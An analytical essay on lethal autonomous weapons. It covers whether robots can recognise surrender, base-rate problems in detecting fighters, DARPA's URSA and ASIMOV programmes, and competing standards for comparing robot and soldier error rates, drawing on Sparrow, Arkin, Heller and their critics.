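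*Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British campaign group Article 36, explains that wounds protect a fighter if they leave him defenceless. A robot therefore cannot judge by blood on his jacket or by movement alone, since a wounded man who moves may be reaching for a tourniquet or a grenade. If he has been still for ten minutes and his rifle lies out of reach, there are much better grounds for leaving him alone, but the robot must have watched him for those ten minutes. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) includes a scenario in which software has a more modest job. An aerial drone reports through an AI assistant that it has detected wounded soldiers, and the operator decides what to do next.

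### Recognising surrender

Sparrow argues that surrender is harder for a robot to recognise than a weapon. The robot has to perceive what people are doing as well as what they are, and the signs of surrender vary by country and type of unit. Tank crews typically surrender by turning the turret backwards, opening the hatches and standing on or beside the vehicle, which software might well recognise. Sparrow considers it extremely difficult to recognise surrender by infantry and irregular fighters in towns or jungle.

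For Sparrow, recognising surrender means recognising intentions. People who surrender intend to stop fighting, to put themselves in the enemy's hands, and to make this so plain that the enemy would be negligent not to see it. A man who drops his rifle and runs may have stopped fighting without surrendering. Some people also fake surrender. The law forbids doing this to gain an advantage, which lawyers call a form of perfidy, but a robot that always held fire at raised hands would encourage it. Fighters could raise their hands when the robot appeared and pick up their rifles when it had gone. If the robot learned to fire anyway, it would eventually kill someone who was really surrendering.

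Robots also cannot take prisoners. Sparrow thinks that people who surrendered to a robot would be entitled to rejoin the fight after a reasonable time if no soldiers were nearby to capture them. An army that expected this might treat every surrender to a robot as a trick.

Sparrow expected these difficulties to last for perhaps several decades. He was probably too pessimistic about perception, since raised empty hands are now fairly easy for software to detect. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) answers critics who doubt that machines can pick up the subtle cues of surrender or civilian status, and argues that modern autonomous weapons, despite their limits, are a step towards less brutal war. A robot that held fire at any plausible sign of surrender would not need to infer intent. But its makers would have to accept that enemies will fool it, and it would still have to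 handle unusual gestures, such as a man raising only one arm because the other is broken.

Soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to a robot, but this does not show that a robot can recognise surrender. *Russian Soldiers Seen Surrendering to Gun-Wielding Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) describes the video of the January surrender near Lyman. Three men come out of a building with their arms raised in front of a Droid TW, a robot armed with a machine gun. One of them appears to be covered in blood, and a separate drone seems to be watching. The Droid TW has AI for identifying targets, but a human operator was controlling it and could see the men's hands.

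*Niciun risc pentru trupele noastre*, Antena 3's Romanian account of a Business Insider interview, reports that the surrender surprised Oleg Fedorishin, head of research at the manufacturer DevDroid, though he says it was not the only one. He suspects that Ukrainian soldiers were nearby, in which case they could take the men prisoner. The article also describes Russian soldiers holding up written messages to the cameras of aerial drones, and a video that Ukraine released in 2022 to teach them how to surrender to one. The two sides are in effect developing a new convention for surrender, but it relies on a person reading the message.

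A much larger surrender followed in the autumn. In *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, Kottasová and Vlasova (2026) report Ukraine's claim that it captured more than 250 Russians in an operation that included robots with heavy guns, which were dropped more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines and controlled from distant command centres. CNN could not verify this. The army's video shows human captors guarding the prisoners. Some prisoners describe eating bark and grass, so hunger may have contributed as much to the surrender as the robots did. An army is also unlikely to publish footage of a surrender that a robot's operator failed to notice.

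Sparrow considers several ways round the problem of recognising surrender. A robot could ask a person's permission before every attack, but it would then be useless when the enemy jammed the link or events moved too fast. It could attack only people who were firing, but then it could not attack fighters who were moving into position, and enemies would soon learn to stop firing when it came near, which the law allows. Soldiers could carry radio beacons that signalled surrender, but insurgents would probably not have them, and a soldier who had lost his beacon could not surrender. Sparrow prefers to limit autonomous weapons to combat where surrender is easy to recognise or hardly arises, such as fighting between ships or aircraft, which would keep them out of towns.

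If a weapon cannot recognise surrender, Sparrow thinks much depends on how long it operates after a person last checked the target. A submarine crew that fires a torpedo at a warship commits no crime if the ship surrenders while the torpedo is on its way. Likewise, an operator who can see a gunman at a window might let a robot aim and fire over the next three seconds. A robot left to guard a street overnight is different, because nobody will have checked whether a man who walks into view is trying to surrender.

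### Ten fighters among a thousand people

A good detector can still produce mostly false alarms where fighters are rare. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 people in a district are fighters, and a detector catches 95 per cent of fighters but wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilians. On average it will flag 9.5 fighters and 49.5 of the 990 civilians, so roughly five out of six people it flags (49.5 ÷ 59) are civilians.

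Catching more fighters would hardly make the alerts more reliable. A detector that caught all 10 would still be right in only 17 per cent of its alerts. To be right in 90 per cent of alerts, a detector could flag only about one of the 990 civilians for every 9.5 fighters it caught, a false-alarm rate of roughly 0.1 per cent. Engineers would have to cut the original false-alarm rate to about a fiftieth without missing any more fighters.

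The mix of people matters as much as the software. With the same detector, the results would be:

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 50 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |

If an army tested the robot on a range where half of the figures were hostile, 95 per cent of its alerts would be correct. Soldiers who learned to trust it there would be badly wrong to trust its alerts as much in the district, even with the same software. Patriot crews in 2003 had a similar problem because there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile.

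The calculation also assumes that the robot checks each person once. If it checked each person ten times and its errors were independent, it would flag about 400 of the 990 civilians at least once. Repeated checks can instead reduce false alarms if the robot flags only people whom every check identifies as fighters. With two independent checks that had the same error rates, it would flag about nine fighters and two or three civilians, so nearly 80 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

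### DARPA's URSA programme

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to build a system around such further checks. The system, *URSA* (Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy), was meant to detect hostile people in towns before US troops met them, which foot patrols now do at considerable risk. According to Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018), it was meant to measure how people reacted to events around them, including some that the system itself created. Williams (2019) reports in *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* that four companies won first-phase contracts totaling $22.6 million.

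URSA's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, took the method from military checkpoints. In Defense One's *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?*, he describes a van approaching at 55 miles an hour. Soldiers have 15 seconds to decide whether it is full of explosives or children, and it would look the same from outside either way. So they put up a stop sign, then perhaps send up a flare or fire a warning shot, and learn something from the driver's response each time. An URSA drone would likewise fly up to a stranger in the street, give a warning or an instruction such as "turn north", and watch what the person did. It might try again by shining a laser on the ground or making a popping sound. A soldier would then receive the video, the location and a record of the responses.

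In URSA, software would do more of the work while suspicion was low, and people would take over as suspicion rose. A person would make the final decision on how to respond to a threat. Daniels and Williams, who worked on the programme's ethics, stress that URSA was not a weapon.

DARPA brought in ethics advisers before it signed any contracts. A panel of lawyers, philosophers and other academics met every quarter and gave written guidance. Scharre, one of the advisers, says in Defense One's *Here’s the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* that he is more comfortable with machines that present facts than with machines that make judgements. On that view, a screen could show the soldier that a man had ignored two warnings, but should not label him hostile.

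URSA's tests measure whether people obey, which may not show whether they are hostile. Root said in the interview that anyone who stayed outside after a warning would have hostile intent, but he then listed reasons innocent people might stay, such as being deaf or being on a noisy street. He also said that innocent suspects are often the angry ones under interrogation, and that someone having a bad day might throw a rock at the drone. A fighter without a uniform could pass every test by following instructions, such as turning north when told to.

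Repeating a test therefore helps less than the calculation with independent checks suggests. Suppose one in five of the civilians flagged at first, about 10 people, have a lasting reason to fail, such as deafness. They will fail the second test too, and only about 43 per cent of the people who fail both will be fighters. A third test would raise this to 46 per cent. Doing much better requires a different kind of test, such as showing a written sign to someone who may not have heard.

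*Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how Ukrainian operators sent a remote-controlled robot to rescue a 77-year-old woman in Lyman who was struggling to leave on her own. They had attached a scrap of blanket to it with the words "grandma, sit down" so that she would see it as friendly. She later said that she had not had the strength to go on. If a drone had ordered her to turn north and she had stayed where she was, that would not have been evidence of hostile intent.

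Root admitted that he was not convinced URSA would work, and that it could make matters worse by terrorising the population. There was little data on how people respond to drones that question them, because nobody had tried it. He still thought it was worth trying, because soldiers and residents were already surprising each other in the street, with deadly results.

Little is known about the programme's results. DARPA planned to begin testing in the 2021 financial year. On April 12, 2023, it demonstrated the technology to senior leaders of the US military police. Bennett (2023), a brigade commander who was there, wrote that they were "highly impressed" and were discussing whether to include URSA in a training exercise. He gave no figures on how often URSA told hostile people from innocent ones, and DARPA does not appear to have published any. A demonstration to potential users is weak evidence,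 because a detector with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent could look excellent when tested on a few actors.

### Whether a robot can afford to wait

Supporters of armed robots can reply that the robots do not need to be so good at recognising fighters, because they can take the risk of waiting. A frightened soldier who sees a long object may shoot because hesitating could get him killed. If a robot holds fire and the object turns out to be a rifle, the army loses a machine. Fedorishin makes this point about false surrenders. A Russian who pretends to give up could set off a grenade among the soldiers who come to collect him, but if a robot comes instead, he destroys only the robot. Sparrow cites a related argument by the roboticist Ronald Arkin that robots better than soldiers at recognising surrender would save some of the people who give up.

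The reply holds when the robot is alone and waiting will bring more information. Another ten seconds may well show that what looked like a rifle is a pipe, but they are unlikely to show that a man with a real rifle is a farmer rather than a fighter.

It also assumes that nobody else depends on the robot. At the junction, a squad is about to cross the street, and if the robot waits for the gunman to fire first, he may shoot at the squad. Even when the robot is alone, the army has to be willing to lose it. A robot holding a section of the front without infantry may be worth far more to its commander than it cost. The robot feels no fear, but people set the rules for when it fires, and a commander short of robots may let it fire sooner.

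Enemies would adapt too. If they knew that the robot never fired first, they could hide their weapons and walk up to it among residents. Once someone fired, the robot would have to identify the shooter in a street where everyone had started to run.

Most importantly, the reply compares a robot with a soldier in the street, although the operator of a remote-controlled robot is already out of danger. Fedorishin, whom TechRadar also quotes, describes operators working from 50 kilometres away and handing over to a colleague during a 24-hour watch. They can hold fire for as long as software can, and they may know about the farmer. The freedom to hold fire is therefore an argument for sending a machine in place of a soldier, but not for letting the machine choose its targets. The only autonomy it supports is letting a robot stop shooting by itself, for example if it lost its link in a crowded market,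 because stopping would not require it to judge who was a fighter. To keep shooting by itself, the robot would need to get every one of those judgements right.

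## How well the robot must behave

Soldiers get some of those judgements wrong too and sometimes fire on civilians by mistake. No army could require its soldiers never to make this mistake, so a robot's occasional errors do not settle whether an army may use it. How often the robot errs and what the army would do without it also matter. Writers on autonomous weapons have proposed or implied at least five standards: a robot should do no worse than an average soldier, do better than a good soldier, perform well enough for a reasonable commander to use it, keep its errors below a fixed limit, or almost never err.

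### One checkpoint, five standards

In this hypothetical example, either an infantry crew or an autonomous robot guards a checkpoint on the edge of a town. Of every 10,000 cars that approach, 7,000 come by day and 3,000 at night, and ten carry bombs. The crew and the robot would each stop eight of the ten bombers, so they differ only in their wrongful engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects that the law protects, including honest mistakes. The table gives invented figures for the civilian cars each would fire on. An army would need a great many trials to establish the real figures.

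| | By day (7,000 cars) | At night (3,000 cars) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average crew | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Good crew | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Robot | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Overall, the robot does better than an average crew, so it seems to meet Corn's condition for fielding such weapons. In *Autonomous weapons systems*, Corn (2016) says an army must be able to validate that they will comply with the law about as reliably as a soldier, or more so. Corn reasons that soldiers are also autonomous, since training and supervision can't make their actions certain, yet nobody doubts that armies may lawfully use them. After dark, however, the robot fires on three cars where an average crew would fire on two, so whether it is "no worse" depends on whether the army compares whole weeks or separate situations.

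The same robot does worse than a good crew, which would fire on only two cars. The higher standard makes sense if the army has a good crew available, because the robot would fire on two more cars than that crew. But if the only alternative is an average crew, rejecting the robot means two more cars are fired on.

A reasonable commander who knew these figures would probably use the robot by day and post soldiers at night. Lawyers already judge attacks similarly, by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. But this standard applies to the commander's decision and only indirectly to the robot. A commander who had seen only the total might reasonably leave the robot on after dark, and civilians could still be harmed as a result.

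Under a limit of five wrongful engagements per 10,000 cars, the robot would pass and the average crew would fail. Under a limit of three, both would fail. If the army applied the limit of five to night-time alone, the robot would fail, because three wrongful engagements in 3,000 cars at night is a rate of ten per 10,000. The law of war does not set a limit, so somebody has to choose one before engineers can compare test results with it.

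Near perfection might mean fewer than one wrongful engagement per 100,000 cars, compared with 40 for the robot and 20 for the good crew. An army that demanded this of robots alone would in effect ban them for now and leave drivers exposed to the mistakes of whichever crew was on duty. The demand is easier to defend when many robots share software, because one bad update could make a rare error common overnight.

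All five standards need a second figure for how many attackers get through, because a robot that never fired would have no wrongful engagements but would be useless at a checkpoint.

Armed forces already accept some weapons that cannot tell a civilian from a fighter. Corn contrasts Phalanx, a gun that automatically shoots down missiles approaching a warship, with the anti-personnel landmine. Neither can recognise a civilian, but a fast, low object heading for a warship at sea is almost certainly a missile, whereas anyone might step on a mine. Phalanx has caused little controversy, while many states have banned the mine. Where a weapon is used can therefore make it acceptable. That reasoning does not apply to an autonomous robot at the checkpoint, where nearly every car that approaches belongs to a civilian.

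### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known case for measuring robots against soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article drawn mainly from his 2009 book, he argues that robots, though not perfect, could eventually commit fewer violations than soldiers do, and that using them could therefore spare civilians.

Arkin bases the claim about soldiers largely on a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq. He also cites a study of the Vietnam War, which reported that all of the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. The study counted witnesses together with killers, so it does not show how many soldiers did the killing. Still, nobody seriously disputes that some soldiers commit violations. Arkin lists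 possible causes, such as revenge after heavy losses, poor training, frustration, unclear orders and pressure to produce a high body count.

Some of those causes would remain if robots replaced the soldiers. A commander who wants a high body count can choose loose settings for a robot. A robot might also carry out an unlawful order that some soldiers would refuse, unless engineers had built in limits that the commander could not remove.

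Arkin gives six reasons why robots could do better:

- They need not protect themselves, so they can hold fire when a target is uncertain.
- They may have better sensors, such as radar that sees through walls.
- They need not feel fear or anger.
- They can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin notes that this may have contributed to the Vincennes disaster.
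- They can combine information from more sources, and faster, than a person can.
- They could report violations by the soldiers beside them, who might behave better as a result.

A remote-controlled robot also offers the freedom to hold fire, better sensors and a record of what soldiers do. But its operator may still be angry about a friend's death, and Arkin adds that distance can make killing feel unreal. Autonomy itself would mainly add steadiness and speed. Neither helps if the software misreads the scene, as the Patriot missile system's software did in 2003 when it classified friendly aircraft as enemies.

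Arkin said the "daunting problems" still to solve included telling fighters from civilians, translating the law into a form that software can use, and making clear who is responsible. He wrote that it was too early to tell whether the work would succeed. His claim that robots could do better than soldiers is a forecast, because he offered no measurements of the two facing the same decisions. Recognition software has improved greatly since he made that claim.

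A lower rate of violations would mean fewer dead civilians if the army sent robots only where it would have sent soldiers, but it might not if the army used them more widely. At the imaginary checkpoint, the robot fires on four cars per 10,000 instead of six. If the army set up twice as many checkpoints because it no longer risked its own people, and each had the same traffic, the robots would fire on eight cars out of 20,000. Arkin compares robots and soldiers "under comparable circumstances", and cheap, expendable robots could change those circumstances.

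### What soldiers in Iraq reported in 2006

The survey was the fourth by a US Army mental health team in Iraq and the first to include questions about battlefield ethics. Between late August and early October 2006, 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines answered anonymously. Arkin reports most of the results below, and an Associated Press story in the Sun Journal gives the exact figures on torture.

| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
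|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Would allow torture to obtain important information | 36% | 39% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

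Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants. Those who were very angry, had seen a lot of combat or showed signs of a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

These results are alarming, but most of them concern attitudes. *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* (Sara Wood, 2007) describes "mistreatment" as stealing from a noncombatant, damaging property unnecessarily, or hitting or kicking someone. The term did not cover shooting anyone. The army's acting surgeon general, Major General Gale Pollock, told reporters that good leadership had kept troops from acting on their thoughts. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the tenth of respondents who said they had mistreated people or property, although the survey does not show that anyone committed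 torture.

Even the basic figures are uncertain. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) includes a table of results for the 1,320 soldiers in the same survey, of whom 13 per cent had damaged property unnecessarily and 6 per cent had hit or kicked a noncombatant. The property figure alone is higher than the overall 10 per cent for soldiers and Marines. In the same table, 44 per cent of the soldiers were willing to report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, whereas Arkin's figure implies 55 per cent.

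The survey team chose units that had seen the most combat, so the results probably do not describe the average American soldier in Iraq. People may also hide misconduct even in an anonymous survey. The larger problem for Arkin is that the survey did not count encounters. To fill in the soldiers' row of the checkpoint table, an army would need to know how many cars its soldiers had stopped, how many they had fired on, and how many of those were carrying civilians. It would also need to include honest mistakes, which a survey about ethics leaves out. The 2006 figures support Arkin's claim that soldiers commit violations, but they do not establish an error rate that a robot would have to improve on.

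Soldiers' behaviour can also change. Warner and colleagues studied an infantry brigade in Iraq whose leaders taught their subordinates battlefield ethics. The sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes and used clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*. Before the training, 13.6 per cent of 397 soldiers said they had damaged property unnecessarily. About three months later, 5.0 per cent of 421 said so. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a noncombatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent.

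Training may not account for all of the improvement. The study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers who had just heard from their commanders that such conduct was wrong may have been less willing to admit to it. The frequency and intensity of combat, which can change a lot in a few months, was the strongest predictor of misconduct. But if even half of the improvement was real, a robot that behaved better than the brigade in summer might not have done so the following spring. An army that spent years developing such a robot while neglecting a 90-minute class would be passing up what may be a quicker way to protect civilians.

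### Who bears the risk and who gains

Simpson and Müller's 2016 defence of autonomous weapons starts from just war theory rather than from adding up deaths. In that theory, a benefit to one person does not automatically make up for a wrong to another. They think the crucial moral question is whether the weapon redistributes risk fairly.

A fixed limit rests on the idea of a tolerance level, which is common in engineering. Engineers might build a flood wall to withstand the worst flood expected in 200 years, knowing a worse one could come. If a worse flood came, the wall would fail, but the engineers might have done nothing wrong, provided the level was fair to the people living behind the wall. Simpson and Müller think that some autonomous weapons could meet a standard of fairness, and that regulating how companies design and make them is a public responsibility.

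When a robot staffs a checkpoint, soldiers gain the most because they no longer stand in front of possible car bombs, while drivers bear the risk of its mistakes. By contrast, the people behind a flood wall both benefit from it and bear the risk that it fails. The checkpoint arrangement looks fair if drivers are also safer than before. If they are less safe, the army has protected its own people by endangering civilians, who never agreed to take part in the war.

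In the invented figures, replacing an average crew with the robot reduces the number of civilian cars hit by day from four to one but raises the number hit at night from two to three. Nurses and bakers who drive to work in the dark therefore face 50% more risk. Someone who only counted deaths could leave the robot on day and night, since the total number of cars hit falls from six to four. Someone who cared about fairness to each group would have to justify to the night drivers why they should face more danger so that soldiers and daytime drivers face less. That would be hard to do when the army could post soldiers at night instead.

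In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues would set a tolerance level by taking into account how likely and how severe the harm is, how good the knowledge behind those estimates is, and how much risk the community is willing to accept. They want the parties concerned to settle this in a joint forum, but acknowledge that it is hard to say who belongs to the community. The drivers at a checkpoint may live in a country that the army has invaded. They have no vote in the army's country, and their own government may not represent them.

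Blanchard and colleagues also point out that some civilians, including people with disabilities, face greater risk than others. A deaf driver who cannot hear a warning runs a much higher risk than four in 10,000.

The British safety principle that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable" could improve on a simple limit. Under this principle, a risk can be tolerable and still need reducing. If a better night camera would prevent two of the robot's mistakes at a modest cost, the army would have to fit it, even if the robot already met the limit. This resembles the legal duty to take feasible precautions, and it would stop the limit from becoming a quota of acceptable deaths.

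### Judging the crew and the robot together

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* (Wood, 2024) argues that reliability belongs to the weapon, its user and the surroundings together, whereas the checkpoint table treats the number of errors as a property of the robot alone. A rifle jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, but a trained marine who keeps sand out of the breech may still get better results in the desert than a novice would in a laboratory. An estimate of the rifle's reliability is therefore of little use unless it specifies who is using the rifle and where.

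Wood also describes missiles that home in on the strongest radio source in their search area. They generally cannot distinguish a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If soldiers fire one where both are present, it may well hit the civilian transmitter even though it worked as designed. Wood blames the soldiers for using it there.

A robot's crew can make a similar difference at the checkpoint, even when the software is the same. If the soldiers know that the robot is poor at night and take over after dark, the robot will fire on one car by day and an average crew on two at night, for a total of three. A good crew will fire on only one at night, for a total of two. That crew would also fire on two if it worked around the clock, but with the robot, no soldier has to stand at the barrier by day.

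Wood concludes that the right comparison is between people using autonomous weapons and people using ordinary ones. At the checkpoint, that means comparing a unit that has the robot with the same unit without it, on the same road, with the training and sleep it would really have. Wood's conclusion also suggests a comparison missing from Arkin's argument, with the same unit using a remote-controlled robot. If a remote operator would have fired on only two cars, then letting the software decide means firing on two more, even though the autonomous robot is safer for drivers than an average infantry crew.

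This approach could let a manufacturer blame any mistake on the crew. An army could also assume a level of skill that its soldiers will not have after a few weeks' training, or after the experienced operators have been killed. It would be safer to judge the robot with the crews it is likely to get than with the engineers who know it best. Wood thinks assessments of reliability will guide particular uses and are unlikely to support blanket conclusions about a weapon. But if a robot proved unsafe with ordinary crews in nearly every kind of town, the contextual evidence Wood wants would justify a general rule against using it in towns.

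### Objections that a better score would not answer

Many critics would object to the robot even if it outperformed every crew. Christof Heyns, a human rights lawyer who reported to the United Nations on unlawful killings, called the problem "death by algorithm" (Heyns, 2017). Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, argue that campaigners should not rest their case on the danger to civilians, because better technology might remove that danger and because the argument suggests that it is acceptable for machines to kill soldiers as long as no civilian gets hurt. They hold that, as a matter of principle, only humans should make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield, which would rule out even a checkpoint robot that shot only bombers.

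It is difficult to say what makes a death caused by a machine undignified. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* notes that people disagree about what dignity is, and that opponents of autonomous weapons have not agreed on a feature that all these weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that always violates dignity. An artillery shell does not understand the value of life either, and the gunner may know nothing about the people it kills.

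The best reply, I think many critics would say, is that somebody decided to fire that shell at those people.

A person who switches on a robot for the night has made no decision about the driver who arrives at three in the morning. The objection is therefore stronger the less the person knew about who would be killed, and much weaker when an officer sends a robot into a trench containing only enemy fighters.

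Sparrow argued in 2007 that it might be unfair to hold anyone responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that would be a war crime for a soldier. The programmers may have warned of the risk, the commander could not predict what the weapon would do, and nobody can punish a machine. A low error rate makes such cases rarer but does not make it clearer who should answer for them. Simpson and Müller reply that fairness in distributing risk matters more than responsibility. A tolerance level at least lets investigators ask who set it, whether the robot met it and whether the commander used the robot in the conditions it covered. But if everyone did their job and the robot still killed a civilian, the civilian's family would have nobody to blame. The family of someone killed by a soldier's honest mistake may also have nobody to blame, but they can learn who fired and ask why.

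Human Rights Watch has called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) quotes its view that these weapons could not meet legal standards and would undermine "essential non-legal safeguards for civilians", one of which is compassion. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) raises the related concern that even strict compliance with the law could conflict with its humanitarian spirit. A law-abiding robot might lack the mercy shown by the American snipers who spared the girl herding goats in Afghanistan.

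In a 2021 position that Blanchard and colleagues quote, the Red Cross called on states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. This would exclude an unpredictable robot even if its average record were good. Blanchard and colleagues reply that predictability is a matter of degree, and that a highly unpredictable system might be acceptable if it could do hardly any harm. That exception would not cover a machine gun at a checkpoint. The Red Cross also recommends ruling out any autonomous weapons that target people, which would exclude the robot however well it performed.

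Proportionality poses a further problem for any score. Suppose a car bomb is approaching the checkpoint with a school bus beside it. Software might estimate how many children shooting at the car would endanger and how many people the bomb could kill, but someone still has to decide how much harm would be excessive. A commander could set a rule in advance, such as never firing within 50 metres of a bus, but might regret it if the bomb were heading for a crowded hospital. The commander would be making that judgement with less information than a person at the scene would have. This is a strong reason to keep a person involved in attacks that may harm bystanders, but a weaker one where no civilians are near.

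### Heller and his critics

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller (2023) rejects the idea that people make war more humane. He argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. Psychological research shows that real people fall far short of this, especially in danger. Heller concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers ever have.

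Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that Heller makes the opposite mistake by comparing real soldiers with an ideal machine. They trace some of his evidence to company claims, including a figure of nearly 95 per cent for a weapon detector, which came from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. They also describe how people use targeting software. In one American system, an operator could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, which leaves 45 seconds for each.

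Schwarz and Renic's criticism of the evidence is persuasive. Some of their complaints about computer vision are out of date because the software has improved, but a good result in a shopping mall is still little evidence that the software would work in a town under fire. They also argue, more fundamentally, that the law of war assumes a human being who understands what killing means, and that it therefore makes no sense to judge people and machines by the same measure of effectiveness.

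*The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025) argues that the law mostly depends on what soldiers can see. A soldier in uniform is a lawful target whatever he intends, and one who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or shows a white flag. Software could learn to recognise such signs. This is plausible for uniforms and white flags, but less so for the hard cases in a town. Heller accepts that some situations need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

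He also argues that the complaint about testing applies to human soldiers. No army can train them for every situation or give them a realistic fear of death in training, while a machine can practise far more often and does not need to feel fear. This is a fair point, but a new soldier already has a lifetime of experience with people, and his mistakes are mostly his own, whereas the same fault can affect many robots.

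Heller's hardest question for critics is whether they would reject autonomous weapons even if these killed fewer civilians. Anyone who puts dignity first has to say yes. At the checkpoint, that would mean accepting six civilian cars hit instead of four so that a person made each decision. Some people will accept that, particularly if they doubt that the weapons would hit fewer cars in a real war. But they should admit that the people in the cars would bear the harm of that choice.

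Although Heller is optimistic, he would allow an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if it could comply with the law at least as well as soldiers there, and the state that wanted to use it would have to show this. The checkpoint robot would meet this standard by day but not at night. Heller thinks weapons in the air and at sea may qualify fairly soon, but weapons for close fighting in dense towns may take decades to qualify, or may never do so.

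To show that a robot matches soldiers, a state also needs to know how often soldiers err. Marta Bo, another critic whom Heller quotes, notes that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking. Heller cites laboratory studies of decision-making and records of how accurately soldiers shoot, but neither gives the rate at which soldiers at a checkpoint mistake a family for bombers. An army cannot meet Heller's burden of proof for the checkpoint until it collects that figure, however good the robot is.

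## Turning law and ethics into test scores

Even if an army knew how often its soldiers fired on the wrong people, it would need the same figure for the robot to compare the two. In January 2024 DARPA, the agency behind the URSA surveillance system, asked researchers to work out how to produce that figure under a programme called ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values). The name also refers to Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer who invented three laws for robots and wrote stories about how they failed.

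### Seven contracts and an uncertain goal

DARPA's *ASIMOV* describes a program that aims to measure how ethically difficult a task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. The program does not build weapons. An army needs both measurements because a robot that makes no mistakes on an empty road may have had an easy task.

In its call for proposals, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), DARPA wanted Autonomy Readiness Levels modeled on Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from the 1970s for how mature a technology is. The new levels would score an autonomous weapon against the Pentagon's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These principles are too broad to test directly. "Governable", for instance, includes being able to switch off a system that misbehaves, so a tester might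 check whether the robot stops when its operator tells it to.

DARPA also wanted testers to be able to look inside the software through what it calls test ports. A robot may hold fire on an armed farmer because it has classified him as a civilian, or because it has misidentified his rifle as a pipe. The farmer survives in both cases, but a robot that misidentified the rifle might also hold fire on a real gunman, or shoot the next farmer whose rifle it recognises.

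By the end of the first year, a benchmark had to be able to measure 80 per cent of the cases and return the correct level in 68 per cent of trials. Both targets were to rise to 95 per cent in the second year. At 68 per cent, about one trial in three would give the wrong level, and the cases that the benchmark could not measure might well be the hardest. Judging whether a level is correct also depends on someone already knowing the right one.

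Defense One's *The big AI research DARPA is funding this year* (2024) reported that DARPA was requesting $22 million for ASIMOV, up from $5 million the year before. In December DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX, Saab, Systems & Technology Research and the University of New South Wales. According to Space Daily, CoVar planned a "mathematics of ethics" that would derive difficulty ratings from diagrams of a scenario and the commander's intent. Deane-Peter Baker, who had earlier compared autonomous weapons with military dogs, leads the New South Wales project. In ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*, he says that international debate has so far been very general and that the project will try to evaluate particular systems. The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't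 know if what we're trying to do is even possible."

The programme's current status is unclear. DARPA planned two one-year phases, so a team that started in late 2024 and continued to the second would finish around the end of 2026. According to HigherGov's summary, *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, the Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2026 still covered ethical benchmarks for autonomous military systems, but the summary does not mention ASIMOV by name. DARPA does not appear to have published overall results or said which teams reached the second phase, though some of the researchers it funds have published their methods.

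### From the ethical governor to a legal score

Before ASIMOV, Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", described in his 2009 book. This software would check each shot against the law of war and the rules of engagement before the robot fired, and block any that broke them. The governor would rely on the robot's identification of objects, so if the robot mistook a pipe for a rifle, the governor would have no basis for blocking the shot.

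The governor was supposed to act during a mission, but *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a score that commanders and operators could consult beforehand. Two of the paper's four authors work at Lockheed Martin, and DARPA funded the project. A weapon would receive a number, and possibly a letter, for each of the Pentagon's five principles. Zero means the proposed use is illegal. One means minimal legal compliance, as defined by a military lawyer, and higher numbers show percentage improvements over that baseline.

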